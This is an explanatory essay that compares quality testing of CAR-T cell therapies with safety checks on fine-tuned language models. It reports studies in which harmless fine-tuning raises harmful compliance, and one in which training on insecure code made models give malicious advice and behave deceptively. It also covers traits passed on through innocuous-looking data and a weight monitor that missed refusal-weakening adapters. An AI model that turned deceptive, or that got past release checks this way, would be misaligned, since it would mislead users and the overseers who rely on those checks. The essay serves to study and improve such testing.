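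Fine-tuning substantially raised the harmful compliance rate for both models on both data sets, and further passes kept it as high or raised it more. Since the data were harmless, a check of the training data like Microsoft's would probably have found nothing wrong. In the further experiment, the rate rose far less when the team trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the new content, rather than the training procedure itself, caused most of the increase.

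With the same data and settings, the rate also varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama trained for four passes on Dolly, it was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Part of that gap could be luck in the test. If each answer is an independent draw and the true rate is p, the standard error of a score from 440 prompts is

√(p(1 − p)/440)

At p = 0.78 this is about 0.02, so the gap of 0.09 is more than four times as large. That comparison makes the gap look more unusual than it is, though, because it uses the highest and lowest of five scores. Five equally harmful models would typically show a gap of nearly 0.05 between the highest and lowest. Chance would produce a gap of 0.09 in only about one such group in a hundred, but the study tested 20 groups under these conditions, and this gap is the widest of the 20.

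Even so, the seed probably has a real effect. The five models answered the same prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty cannot explain the gap, and the true random error is likely below 0.02. Scores also differed between seeds when the team set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero. At that setting the model always picks the most probable token, so the differences came from training.

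A pass therefore applies only to the model that was tested, not to the recipe used to train it. Under a limit of 0.75, which would be far too lenient in practice, one Llama model would pass and its twin would fail. If a customer retrains with the same data and settings, the provider has to test the new model. To certify the recipe, the provider would have to train and test many models with it. Five passes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent among future runs (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a failure rate of 5 per cent would take 59 passes in a row.

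Even a single model's results can vary between runs and settings. Fraser and colleagues tested some models five times each at a temperature of 0.7, and the scores usually varied more after fine-tuning than before. When asked to insult Asian students, one model produced a rebuke in one run and racist abuse in another. Raising the temperature increased the average rate for Llama but made no clear difference for Mistral. The team recommends testing at every setting that users can choose.

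A count of refusals also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. After training on Dolly, the Mistral models gave more toxic answers on average to requests for hate speech, and their worst answers became much worse. Llama carried out more requests after training, but its answers were about as toxic as before. The judge even counted one essentially harmless reply as compliance.

Both open-weight models are small, and the team tested only in English with one set of prompts, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, was safer on average after fine-tuning, although scores again varied widely between seeds. According to the job log, OpenAI evaluated the new model for 13 minutes before enabling it. The improvement suggests that OpenAI's safeguards work, but an outsider cannot tell whether it came from the training, the release check or filters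 during use. A model that had passed the check still wrote "I'm going to kill you if you vote in the election", a kind of output that the team never saw from the original model.

A provider's rules can also disrupt testing by outsiders. Partway through testing, OpenAI flagged the team's account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because ten of the test prompts were on political beliefs. The team dropped those prompts and continued with the remaining 430.

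### False passes and false fails at scale

Microsoft and OpenAI do not publish the error rates of their checks, so estimating the effect of a release test on a large number of models requires invented figures. Suppose customers train 100,000 models, of which 1 per cent are unsafe, and the test catches 80 per cent of the unsafe models and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Released | Rejected | Total |
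|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Safe models | 94,050 | 4,950 | 99,000 |
| All models | 94,250 | 5,750 | 100,000 |

The test reduces the share of unsafe models from 1 per cent beforehand to 0.2 per cent among those released. But 86 per cent of the models it rejects are safe, because safe models far outnumber unsafe ones before testing. A customer whose model fails therefore has good reason to doubt the result.

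That customer will probably try again, since Microsoft invites them to review the data and resubmit. Suppose every customer gets up to three attempts, an unsafe recipe always yields an unsafe model, and each attempt has the same independent chance of passing. Only about 12 of the safe models would still be blocked, but 488 of the 1,000 unsafe recipes would produce a model that passes, since 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. A provider could block many of these models by giving resubmissions a longer test.

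It could also make the test stricter for everyone. A test that caught 95 per cent of unsafe models but wrongly failed 20 per cent of safe ones would pass 50 unsafe models and reject 19,800 safe ones on the first attempt. Fraser and colleagues paid $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Dolly. If each wrongly rejected customer paid that much for one more run, the stricter test would cost about $560,000 more than the current one and stop 150 more unsafe models, or roughly $3,800 for each additional model stopped. That seems worth the money for a model that could do serious harm, though customers would also lose time.

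A manufacturer of CAR-T cells can rarely accept a strict test that wrongly rejects some good batches, because the patient may not live long enough to receive a second batch. Chan and colleagues put the usual wait for cells from an overseas plant at four to eight weeks, and some patients die of their disease before the cells arrive.

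## Whether the test measures what matters to the recipient

A test can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. A CAR-T lot may release plenty of interferon-gamma in the laboratory but not help the patient, and a customised model may refuse every harmful test request but still give one user bad advice. In cell therapy, clinical trials link laboratory results to patient outcomes, although the link is weaker than one might expect. It is less clear what could provide such a link for customised models.

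### Potency is not efficacy

Simon, Bozenhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy*, argue that much of the confusion about potency tests comes from treating separate ideas as one. The table shortens their definitions, and its last column extends them to a model that an insurer has fine-tuned to summarise claims.

| Term | Meaning | CAR-T cells against leukaemia | Insurer's model |
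|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How the product produces its intended effect | The cells recognise cancer cells and kill them | The model picks out what a claims handler needs to know |
| Potency | The attribute that enables the product to do this | Ability to release interferon-gamma on meeting the target | Ability to summarise claims correctly |
| Potency test | A measurement of that attribute | Interferon-gamma measured after mixing with target cells | Score on claims kept out of the training data |
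| Efficacy | The desired effect in the recipient | Remission | Staff settle claims faster and with fewer mistakes |

A product can be potent but not efficacious because the doctor gives it to the wrong patient or because the theory of the disease is wrong. Simon and colleagues give the example of an aspirin tablet that does not relieve a headache. The tablet has probably still blocked its target enzyme, but the headache had another cause. Similarly, an insurer's model could write excellent summaries that nobody reads.

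A product can also fail its potency test and still help the patient, either because it works in a way nobody has thought of or because the test gave a false negative, for example after a reagent had degraded. Interferon-gamma may matter little for CAR-T cells, which can also kill their targets directly. Similarly, a model can score badly because the marking program checks for certain wording, even though staff find its summaries useful.

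The mechanism of many approved cell therapies is uncertain. The US prescribing information for Provenge and for Amtagvi, a melanoma treatment made from the patient's own T cells, describes their mechanisms as unknown. This makes it hard to choose a good potency test. Simon and colleagues counted 27 cell therapies with FDA approval by February 2024, and 16 of them used cell viability as a potency test, which identifies dead cells but doesn't show whether the living ones will help the patient.

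### The Kymriah results

Kymriah (tisagenlecleucel), made by Novartis, was the first CAR-T therapy to reach the US market, in 2017. It attacks cells that carry the protein CD19, including the cancer cells in B-cell leukaemia. Its potency test measures interferon-gamma release.

The main analysis of the trial behind the approval covered 63 children and young adults. Within three months, 52 were in remission, 5 had not responded, and the response of the other 6 was unknown. Simon and colleagues read the published graph as showing that potency results correlated with remission, but with overlap between responders and non-responders. FDA was more cautious, writing in its briefing document for the advisory committee that interferon-gamma production "varied greatly from lot-to-lot", which made it difficult to relate the test to safety or efficacy.

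With only five non-responders, one or two different outcomes could change the findings considerably. Because of the overlap, a limit high enough to reject all five lots that failed to work would also have rejected some that put patients into remission.

Bachanova, Tam and colleagues (2019) later found even less of a connection in *Impact of Tisagenlecleucel Chimeric Antigen Receptor (CAR)-T Cell Therapy Product Attributes*, an analysis of the products given to 115 adults with lymphoma. Interferon-gamma release ranged from 23.7 to 938 femtograms per CAR-positive cell, a 40-fold difference, and patients had lasting responses across the whole range. The share of CAR-positive T cells ranged from 5.3 to 63.2 per cent and showed no relationship with efficacy either.

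The test may still be useful despite these results. Lots that are too weak to pass mostly never reach a patient, so the data include few of the products the test is meant to stop. A driving test would also look like a poor predictor of accidents if researchers studied only people who had passed it. In addition, doses were based on the number of live CAR-positive cells, which evens out some differences between lots, and the cells multiply after infusion, so their effect depends partly on the patient's body. Still, a doctor could not have used the interferon-gamma result to tell any of these 115 patients how the treatment was likely to go.

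### Why FDA can license a product anyway

The evidence that Kymriah works came from remissions in patients and did not depend on measuring interferon-gamma. The remission rate in the trial was 82.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 70.9 to 91.0. The investigators had set out to show that the true rate was above 20 per cent, and the result was well above that.

The release test only checks whether a new lot resembles the lots in the trial. The trial shows that lots made by this process, with test results in this range, helped most patients. If a new lot comes from the same process and its result is in the same range, the next patient can expect roughly the same odds. This holds even if a higher result within the range doesn't mean a better outcome. According to FDA's *Potency Assurance for Cellular and Gene Therapy Products* (2023), the test does not have to mimic the product's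 mechanism, as long as it measures an attribute that matters for potency and is at risk of going wrong.

That document has been a draft for three years. In August 2026, FDA published another draft guidance, on testing the potency of treatments that stimulate the immune system against an existing disease. AABB's *FDA Publishes Two CGT Product Development Guidances* (2026), a notice from an association for blood and cell therapies, describes the new draft as a supplement to the 2023 one.

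Regulators can learn from this approach whether a product works, but rarely why. Of the trials behind the 27 approved therapies, 21 had no comparison group. Simon and colleagues found only two that revealed much about the mechanism. One was the Provenge trial, which gave some patients activated cells and others unactivated cells. Without such comparisons, a manufacturer can go on for years testing an attribute that has little to do with the benefit.

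### What could play the part of the trial for a model

The nearest equivalent for a company's model would be a controlled pilot. The insurer could assign incoming claims at random to staff who use the customised model or to staff who work as before, and have auditors count the mistakes in both groups. Suppose staff make mistakes in 5 per cent of claims and the model would reduce this to 4 per cent. The insurer would need about 6,700 claims in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A large insurer could run a pilot of this size in weeks.

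For a person with their own model who makes ten requests a day, the same comparison would take more than three and a half years, and the service would have retrained the model many times by then. A trial can detect a large improvement much faster, but detecting rare harms would take even longer.

A provider could instead use the two-step argument from cell therapy. It would run trials on a sample of customised models, then use a release test to check that each new model resembles them. A provider with thousands of customers could in principle collect far more data on how test scores relate to outcomes than Novartis had from 63 patients. But resemblance is harder to define for fine-tuned models, because all Kymriah lots have the same purpose, whereas one customer may want claims summaries and the next marketing copy.

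The release checks at Microsoft and OpenAI do not measure outcomes for users, so their usefulness depends on how closely the automated scores match actual harm. Two studies from 2026 suggest that fine-tuning itself can distort those scores.

### When nonsense counts as danger

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open-weight models on five harmless data sets. Four of the data sets had answers that a program could check, so the team could see whether each model had learned its task. After each pass over the data, the team gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from several collections, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

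One of the data sets, ARC, consists of multiple-choice school science questions, so training on it teaches a model to reply with a single letter. Some of the models then replied this way to everything else, so a model asked for help with a crime might answer "B". Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

The effect on the scores can be large. For one Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, training on ARC raised accuracy from 78 to 87 per cent, but the share of answers marked unsafe also rose, from 27 to 49 per cent. The team then applied SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts an adapter to preserve the original model's safety training. Accuracy barely changed, at 86 per cent, and the unsafe share fell to about 6 per cent. SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent, so part of the apparent safety gain probably came from the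 model writing in whole sentences again.

In a release check, this error could block a harmless quiz model. The opposite error could let a harmful model through. A single-letter answer is harmless in reply to an open question, but it may be harmful if the user has listed four ways to poison someone and asked which works best. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the model's task. They also recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how unpredictable the answers are to another language model, because a high value can mean the answers are nonsense.

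The conclusion can also change with the choice of prompts or judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. A second judge counted how often the models complied with a request, whether or not the answer was harmful. For the smallest Llama model, trained on the general instructions in Alpaca, compliance often rose over the passes while harmfulness fell. This may help explain why Fraser and colleagues, who counted compliance, found that further training kept the rate high or raised it, whereas most models in the newer study became safer again in later passes.

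### A real change that the classifier overstates

The second study, *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026), compared another classifier, Qwen3Guard, with human readers. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave it 291 harmful requests in each language and had Qwen3Guard mark the answers.

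In Korean, the share of answers that the classifier flagged rose from 5.2 to 17.9 per cent, averaged over three training runs, but the team detected no change in English. The Korean rate rose about as much when the training data contained no Korean. A company that tested its fine-tuned model only in English, or only in the languages of its training data, could therefore miss the problem.

Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from the original model and from one fine-tuned version, without knowing which was which. All three found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning. The readers' marks showed rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 percentage points, about 40 to 75 per cent of the 14.1-point rise the classifier had measured for this version.

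The human evidence is mixed. One author had read Korean answers in the same way and detected no rise, although the count moved in the same direction (5 unsafe answers before and 11 after, on 145 prompts). The team treats the three outside readings as exploratory. With a second model, IBM's Granite, two of four readers detected a rise.

A test with harmless prompts suggests that the exaggeration arose partly because the classifier reacted to the new style of the answers. The share of Korean answers to these prompts that it flagged rose by 5.5 points after the model was fine-tuned. If the same reaction accounts for 5.5 points of the rise on harmful requests, the average rise there shrinks from 12.7 to 7.2 points. This correction is rough, because nobody read the answers to the harmless prompts, and some of them may really have been worse.

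A classifier's mistakes cancel out in a comparison of the same model before and after training only if the classifier makes the same mistakes on both versions. Testers often assume that they cancel out, but here the classifier made more mistakes on the fine-tuned version. Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend scoring harmless prompts along with the harmful ones and having a native speaker read a sample blind. The readers' ratings are a closer measure of actual harm than the classifier's, but they are ratings of text and do not show what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

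### Inspecting the weights

Another approach is to examine the adapter itself instead of the model's answers. This needs no prompts or judge, and a provider could do it as soon as a customer uploads an adapter. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested this approach on 38 adapters for one Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

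Paul made most of the adapters for the purpose:

- 10 healthy adapters, trained to imitate good answers.
- 8 adapters trained to prefer harmful answers to harmless ones.
- 6 adapters trained to prefer unhelpful answers to helpful ones.
- 10 "steering" adapters, calculated directly from the model's internal activity, without any training. Six of them were meant to weaken refusals and four to make the model flatter the user.

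The remaining four came from an earlier pilot. The harmful and unhelpful adapters were all trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour one answer in each pair.

The inspection starts from the correction BA that the adapter adds to a layer. Any such matrix can be split into simple parts:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ

There are at most eight parts because the adapters have rank 8. Each σ measures the strength of one part, and the parts are listed from strongest to weakest. For each part, the vector v describes which pattern in the layer's input triggers it, and u describes how the part changes the output.

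From these parts, Paul's program calculates three kinds of features for every adapted matrix. The first is size, for example the square root of σ₁² + … + σ₈². The second is shape, meaning how evenly the strength is spread. One such measure, the stable rank, is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₈²) / σ₁²

This equals 1 if a single part has all the strength and 8 if all parts are equally strong. The third is direction, measured by how closely the vectors u line up with those of an average healthy adapter.

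Paul then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to about two thirds of the adapters to find which combinations of features go with which kind of training, and tests it on the rest. The result is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The AUC was 1.00 both for separating healthy adapters from altered ones and for telling apart every pair of types. Direction features were by far the most useful, while size mostly reflected how long training lasted.

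The test sets were tiny, however. The comparison of healthy and altered adapters used 11. Even if the test made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be as high as 24 per cent, by the same calculation as for test prompts. The comparison of harmful and unhelpful adapters used five. If three were of one type and two of the other, ranking them at random would separate the two types perfectly one time in ten.

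The comparison with healthy adapters is also weak because they were trained by imitation and the harmful ones by DPO, so the program may have learned partly to recognise the training method instead of the harm. Adapters trained by DPO to give better answers would have been a useful check, but the set of 38 did not include a group of them. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful adapters avoids this problem because both groups were trained with the same method and settings.

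#### From the weights to behaviour

Paul also gave the models 330 harmful requests. The healthy models carried out 11 per cent on average, and those trained to prefer harmful answers carried out 27 per cent. Across 24 adapters (the healthy, harmful and unhelpful ones), the rank correlation between the inspection score and harmful compliance was 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean that the adapters ranked in the same order on both measures, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

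The correlation is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the healthy adapters scored close to 0 and the others close to 1, so it mainly reflects the difference between two groups. The unhelpful adapters also scored close to 1, but they carried out only 15 per cent of the harmful requests, not much more than the healthy ones did. The inspection would have raised false alarms about most of them if used as a test for harmful compliance, because it detected unusual training, which is not necessarily dangerous.

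#### A complete failure on another method

Paul then took a version of the test trained on DPO and healthy adapters and applied it to the steering adapters. The ranking was completely inverted, with every steering adapter scoring lower than every DPO adapter (an AUC of 0.00). A provider relying on this test would have approved the steering adapters.

It might not have mattered much in this case, because the steering adapters did not work and the models that used them produced only repetitive gibberish. Llama Guard marked 99 per cent of this output as unsafe, the same mistake it made with single letters, whereas GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 answers. The inversion may therefore come from a faulty method of making adapters, and a working alternative to DPO might give a different result. Paul concludes that a weight monitor should be calibrated separately for each training method.

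Any test, including weight inspection, is valid only for the kind of product on which someone has checked it. Interferon-gamma limits from the Kymriah trial do not apply to another CAR-T product made by a different process. A classifier that works on ordinary English answers may fail on single letters or Korean text from a fine-tuned model.

FDA recommends checking a cell therapy's potency test by running it on samples known to be non-potent, ideally from a nearly identical product that lacks the attribute in question, and confirming that they fail. Model providers could do the same with deliberately bad models, which are much easier to make than bad cells. Whenever a provider introduced a new training method, it could use that method to make good and bad adapters and check that the release test still distinguished them. If the test caught all 59 of 59 bad adapters, the provider could be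 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 5 per cent of that kind. Training those 59 adapters would cost about $2,200 at the $38 per run that Fraser and colleagues paid.

However, Paul made all the bad adapters on purpose, and a model that goes wrong by accident, after training on harmless data, may have different traces in its weights.

### The same advice for different people

Even a perfect judge of answers could miss a harm that depends on who receives the answer. A strict diet plan may be fine for most people who want to lose weight but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A tester who sees only the question and the answer will probably pass the plan.

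In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters using three general models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote questions about health and money based on what people ask on Reddit. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. An AI judge then rated the same answers twice on a seven-point scale, once with no information about the user and once with the user's profile.

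Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe" on the scale. For users with low vulnerability, the profile left the score the same or raised it slightly. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". This happened with all three models and on both topics.

Users could reduce the problem by telling the model about themselves, so the team repeated the experiment with one, three or five personal facts in the question. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between the ratings with and without the profile. The choice of facts made no significant difference. The facts people said they would mention largely matched those the professionals considered most relevant.

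The main weakness is the judge, which the team did not check against human experts. It might give almost any advice a lower score when the user's profile mentions debts and illness. Adding a profile did not by itself lower the scores for users with low vulnerability, which is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its exact size.

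The experiment did not include customised models. A model trained on one person's data could do better, because it may learn enough about the person's situation to give suitable advice, or worse, because it may also learn to repeat the person's habits and opinions, including the risky ones.

Medicine deals with differences between patients partly by limiting who may receive a product. For example, the FDA approved Kymriah for patients up to age 25 with a particular form of leukaemia that had resisted treatment or relapsed at least twice. Similarly, the provider of a company's model could state which users and tasks the tests covered, such as trained claims staff summarising motor claims.

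This is much harder for a personal model. It is intended for one person, whose circumstances change. Someone who loses a job or falls ill may need different advice the next day, and may not want to tell the provider what happened. Kempermann and colleagues recommend testing against profiles with different levels of vulnerability, which a provider could do without knowing the real user. Using three profiles instead of one generic user would increase a test of 30,000 prompts to 90,000 for each model, and the test could still miss a combination of problems that none of the profiles contains.

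## Checking the patient's cells and the customer's data

Manufacturers can also look for problems by testing the starting material before they make anything. FDA warns that the patient's cells can be a major source of variation in the quality and function of CAR-T lots. Rejecting unsuitable cells early can spare a patient weeks of waiting for a product that would have failed.

### What the collected cells have to contain

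FDA advises manufacturers to develop acceptance criteria for the collected cells as they gain experience, such as minimums for the number of cells, the percentage that are alive and the percentage with CD3, a protein that marks T cells. FDA also recommends testing for microbes before production starts, or at least keeping a sample. If the finished product fails its sterility test, the manufacturer can check whether the contamination came from the patient's material.

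Screening begins with a blood count before the cells are collected. *Management guidelines for paediatric patients receiving chimeric antigen receptor T cell therapy* gives more than 500 lymphocytes (the white cells that include T cells) per microlitre of blood as the preferred level, although more than 100 can be acceptable. Novartis asks for a collection of at least 1 billion T cells to make Kymriah. Vučinić, Tumewu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of cellular composition and T‐cell senescence of mononuclear cell concentrates* that values from 0.51 to 0.99 billion count as 1 billion, so the minimum in practice is about half the stated one.

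Most patients clear this limit easily. In *Current Challenges in Providing Good Leukapheresis Products for Manufacturing of CAR-T Cells*, the median collection contained 3.8 billion T cells, and 99.9 per cent of the cells were alive. Manufacturing can also succeed with fewer cells than the limit. One of the 134 British patients in *Intention-to-treat outcomes utilising a stringent event definition in children and young people* had fewer T cells in the collection than the manufacturer's guidance required, but the manufacturer still made a successful product.

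Meeting the criteria does not reliably lead to success. Vučinić and colleagues studied 56 collections that their hospital in Leipzig sent to Novartis. All 56 met the criteria, but 22 (39 per cent) did not lead to a product within specification. Production stopped early in 12 cases, and the finished product was out of specification in the other 10. Sixteen of the 22 failed because the cells had not multiplied enough. The smallest collection that failed contained about 1.6 billion T cells, well above the minimum, while one with just under 1 billion succeeded.

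The condition of the T cells helps explain this. T cells that have been activated many times gradually lose two surface proteins, CD27 and CD28, and eventually stop dividing. Successful collections had a median of 3.1 billion T cells with both proteins, compared with 1.7 billion in failed ones. Nearly 90 per cent of collections above a cut-off of about 3.5 billion succeeded. The cut-off would make a poor acceptance limit, however, because 47 per cent of the collections below it also succeeded. The team also chose it to fit these collections, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

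### Why disease and earlier treatment matter

Patients usually receive CAR-T cells after other treatments have failed, and those treatments can damage their T cells. In Leipzig, collections from patients who had received more than three earlier lines of treatment contained a median of 1.8 billion T cells with both proteins, compared with 3.2 billion for the other patients.

Bendamustine, a chemotherapy drug for lymphoma that also kills healthy lymphocytes, has drawn the most attention. *Risk factors for CAR T-cell manufacturing failure and patient outcomes*, a report from the UK National CAR T Panel, covers 981 lymphoma patients approved for CAR-T therapy. Manufacturing failed for 38 of them (3.9 per cent), yielding no product or one that did not meet specification. The investigators compared these patients with 38 others whose manufacturing had succeeded. Nine of the patients with a failure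 (23.7 per cent) had received bendamustine in the previous six months, compared with none of the others. Bendamustine was the only factor known beforehand that was associated with failure.

These figures allow only a rough estimate of the risk for a patient who has recently had bendamustine. If the comparison patients are typical of all 943 whose manufacturing succeeded, then at most about 8 per cent of the 943 (about 72 people) had recently received the drug, at 95 per cent confidence. The failure rate after recent bendamustine would then be at least 9 in 81, or 11 per cent, nearly three times the average. However, 29 of the 38 failures happened without recent bendamustine, so avoiding the drug would have prevented at most a quarter of them.

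A nationwide Japanese survey, *Risk factors for CAR-T cell manufacturing failure among DLBCL patients* (2023), also links manufacturing failure to earlier bendamustine treatment. Of the patients with a failure, 43.3 per cent had received the drug at some time, compared with 14.8 per cent of those without one. These figures imply a failure rate of about 19 per cent for patients who had received bendamustine and about 5 per cent for the rest.

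Other evidence is less clear. In Leipzig, bendamustine was more common among the failures (10 of 22) than the successes (8 of 32), but the difference could be due to chance. *Brexucabtagene autoleucel for relapsed or refractory mantle cell lymphoma*, a British study of a different lymphoma and product, found a failure rate of 16.3 per cent and no link with bendamustine. Failure was instead associated with signs of extensive disease, such as cancer cells in the blood on the day of collection.

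Recent treatment with bendamustine may also make a successfully manufactured product less effective. According to MDedge's *Preapheresis bendamustine worsens CAR T-cell therapy outcomes in relapsed or refractory LBCL* (2023), 40 per cent of patients who received the drug in the nine months before cell collection responded to the CAR-T cells, compared with 66 per cent of those who had never received it. Doctors did not assign the drug at random, so the patients who received it may have been harder to treat anyway.

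A patient's treatment history is more useful for planning treatment than for rejecting patients. About four in five of the Japanese patients who had received bendamustine still got a successful product, so refusing them all would have done more harm than good. A doctor who expects a patient to need CAR-T therapy can collect the cells before giving bendamustine, or choose another drug.

### One leukaemic cell

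In 2018, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania described a leukaemia relapse that began with a single cell. The patient, a 20-year-old man, relapsed more than eight months after receiving Kymriah, The Hospitalist reported. During production, the vector had inserted the CAR gene into a leukaemic cell as well as into his T cells. The CAR attached to CD19 on the leukaemic cell's own surface, hiding this target from the CAR-T cells, and the cell survived and multiplied. *Optimizing the Clinical Impact of CAR-T Cell Therapy* reports that the patient later received chemotherapy and two treatments aimed at another protein, CD22, but died of complications of the leukaemia.

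MDedge quotes the investigators as saying this was the only case among 369 patients reported worldwide. From one case, the true rate could plausibly be between 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 66. A later laboratory study, *Anti-CD19 CARs displayed at the surface of lentiviral vector particles promote transduction*, suggests one way it can happen. Some vector particles carry the CAR on their surface, which helps them attach to cells with CD19, including leukaemic cells. The laboratory conditions made such events easier to detect, and the events are probably much rarer in real production.

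A normal release panel has almost no chance of finding such a cell. The Australian limit of 2 per cent for B cells and monocytes would allow up to 2 million of them in a dose of 100 million cells. If the dose contained one modified leukaemic cell and the laboratory examined 100,000 cells, the chance that the sample even included that cell would be 1 in 1,000.

Testing the collected cells would not have helped either, because leukaemic cells are expected in a leukaemia patient's blood, and this one was like the others until the vector entered it. The investigators therefore called for better ways to remove leftover tumour cells during manufacturing.

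### How harmless data can weaken safety

Training data can also look harmless and still cause trouble once training begins, as happened with the models that Fraser and colleagues trained.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each of 100 harmful requests, they recorded the model's activity on one answer that complied and one that refused. The average difference between the two is a "compliance direction", a pattern that grows stronger when the model complies with a request. They found a second direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

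After the team fine-tuned the model on harmless examples, its activity on harmful requests shifted clearly towards compliance. Harmful and harmless requests still produced distinct activity, so the model apparently could distinguish them but had become more likely to answer. This shift is plausible because ordinary instruction data consist almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers.

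Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked changes in the model's weights instead. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and called the resulting change in its weights a "danger direction". When they then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily in that direction. Safety first fell from about 5 to 4 on the team's scale, then dropped below 1, even though the weights were by then moving more slowly. A customer who finds a model safe after a short training run therefore cannot assume that it will be safe after a longer run on the same data.

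Dolly training's overlap with the danger direction may partly reflect their shared training method. The team made the danger direction by training the model to imitate harmful answers, and Dolly training also works by imitation, whereas the "safety direction" they used for comparison came from preference training. Still, moving the original model's weights along the danger direction made the model less safe, so the direction is related to harm in some way.

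Some training examples make a model far more likely to comply with harmful requests than others. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on different sets of 1,000 Dolly examples. The original model's harmful compliance rate was 13 per cent. It rose to 37 per cent with a random set and 91 per cent with the examples that pointed most strongly towards compliance, and fell to 2 per cent with those that pointed least towards it. With the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard, a content filter, rated safest, the rate was 67 per cent, far worse than with the random set. The team also used Llama Guard to judge the models' answers, so its known mistakes on fine-tuned models may have inflated some of these rates.

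### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In emergent misalignment, a model trained to do one narrow undesirable thing starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues discovered it. They trained models on 6,000 programming examples in which the answer contained insecure code that the request had not asked for. After training, the models also gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and expressed hostile views in conversations unrelated to programming.

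Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code when the user explained that it was for a harmless educational purpose, so flaws in the code are not enough to cause the problem. One possible explanation is that the model learns to harm unsuspecting users and carries this over to other subjects, but does not learn this when a student asks for insecure code and receives it.

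This could happen by accident if a company fine-tuned a model on its own old software. A filter for violence or hate would not flag the code, but a security scanner might.

The finding has held up in other models. Another researcher repeated the procedure on a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, and Reddy and colleagues found that both this model and one of the original Qwen models gave clearly harmful answers to ordinary questions. They also cite work from 2026 in which models trained on different kinds of narrow bad data developed a similar internal pattern.

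A release test made up only of harmful requests could miss emergent misalignment, which appears in answers to innocent questions. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on the same kinds of code and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. The rate was 40.8 per cent before training, 45.4 per cent after insecure code and 47.9 per cent after secure code, so insecure code did no more damage than secure code on this test.

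### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is harder still to detect. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a "student" model trained on the output of a biased "teacher" model can acquire the teacher's bias, even if the output is unrelated to that bias, such as sequences of numbers. This matters for customised models because customers often use another AI model to write some of their training data.

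Wang, Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with four harmless stand-ins that are easy to measure: preferences for pandas, New York, the United Kingdom and Ronald Reagan. People and language models screened the training examples to remove anything that seemed related to the preference. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with LoRA and asked it questions such as who its favourite leader was. The model named Reagan in 9.4 per cent of answers before training and in 98.4 per cent after three passes over 8,747 examples.

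Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could tell these data from ordinary data. The panda data raised the preference for pandas to 63.4 per cent in a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. In the early experiments, traits passed between models of the same family, but Wang, Xu and colleagues cite later work in which traits also passed between models of different families. Choosing a teacher model from another developer is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

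### Predicting the result before training

Wang, Xu and colleagues call the task of predicting such effects Data2Behavior. Their method for it runs the training examples through the untrained base model without changing any weights. For each example, it records the model's internal activity at the last token, a long list of numbers h. It then averages these over all n examples:

h̄ = (1/n) · Σᵢ hᵢ

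The tester then asks the base model a test question and adds this average to its activity a while it answers:

a′ = a + α · h̄

The number α sets the strength of the addition, and the calculation is done separately at every layer of the model. If the data contain a hidden preference for pandas, the average may contain a faint trace of it, and adding the average should make the model name pandas more often. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

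| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

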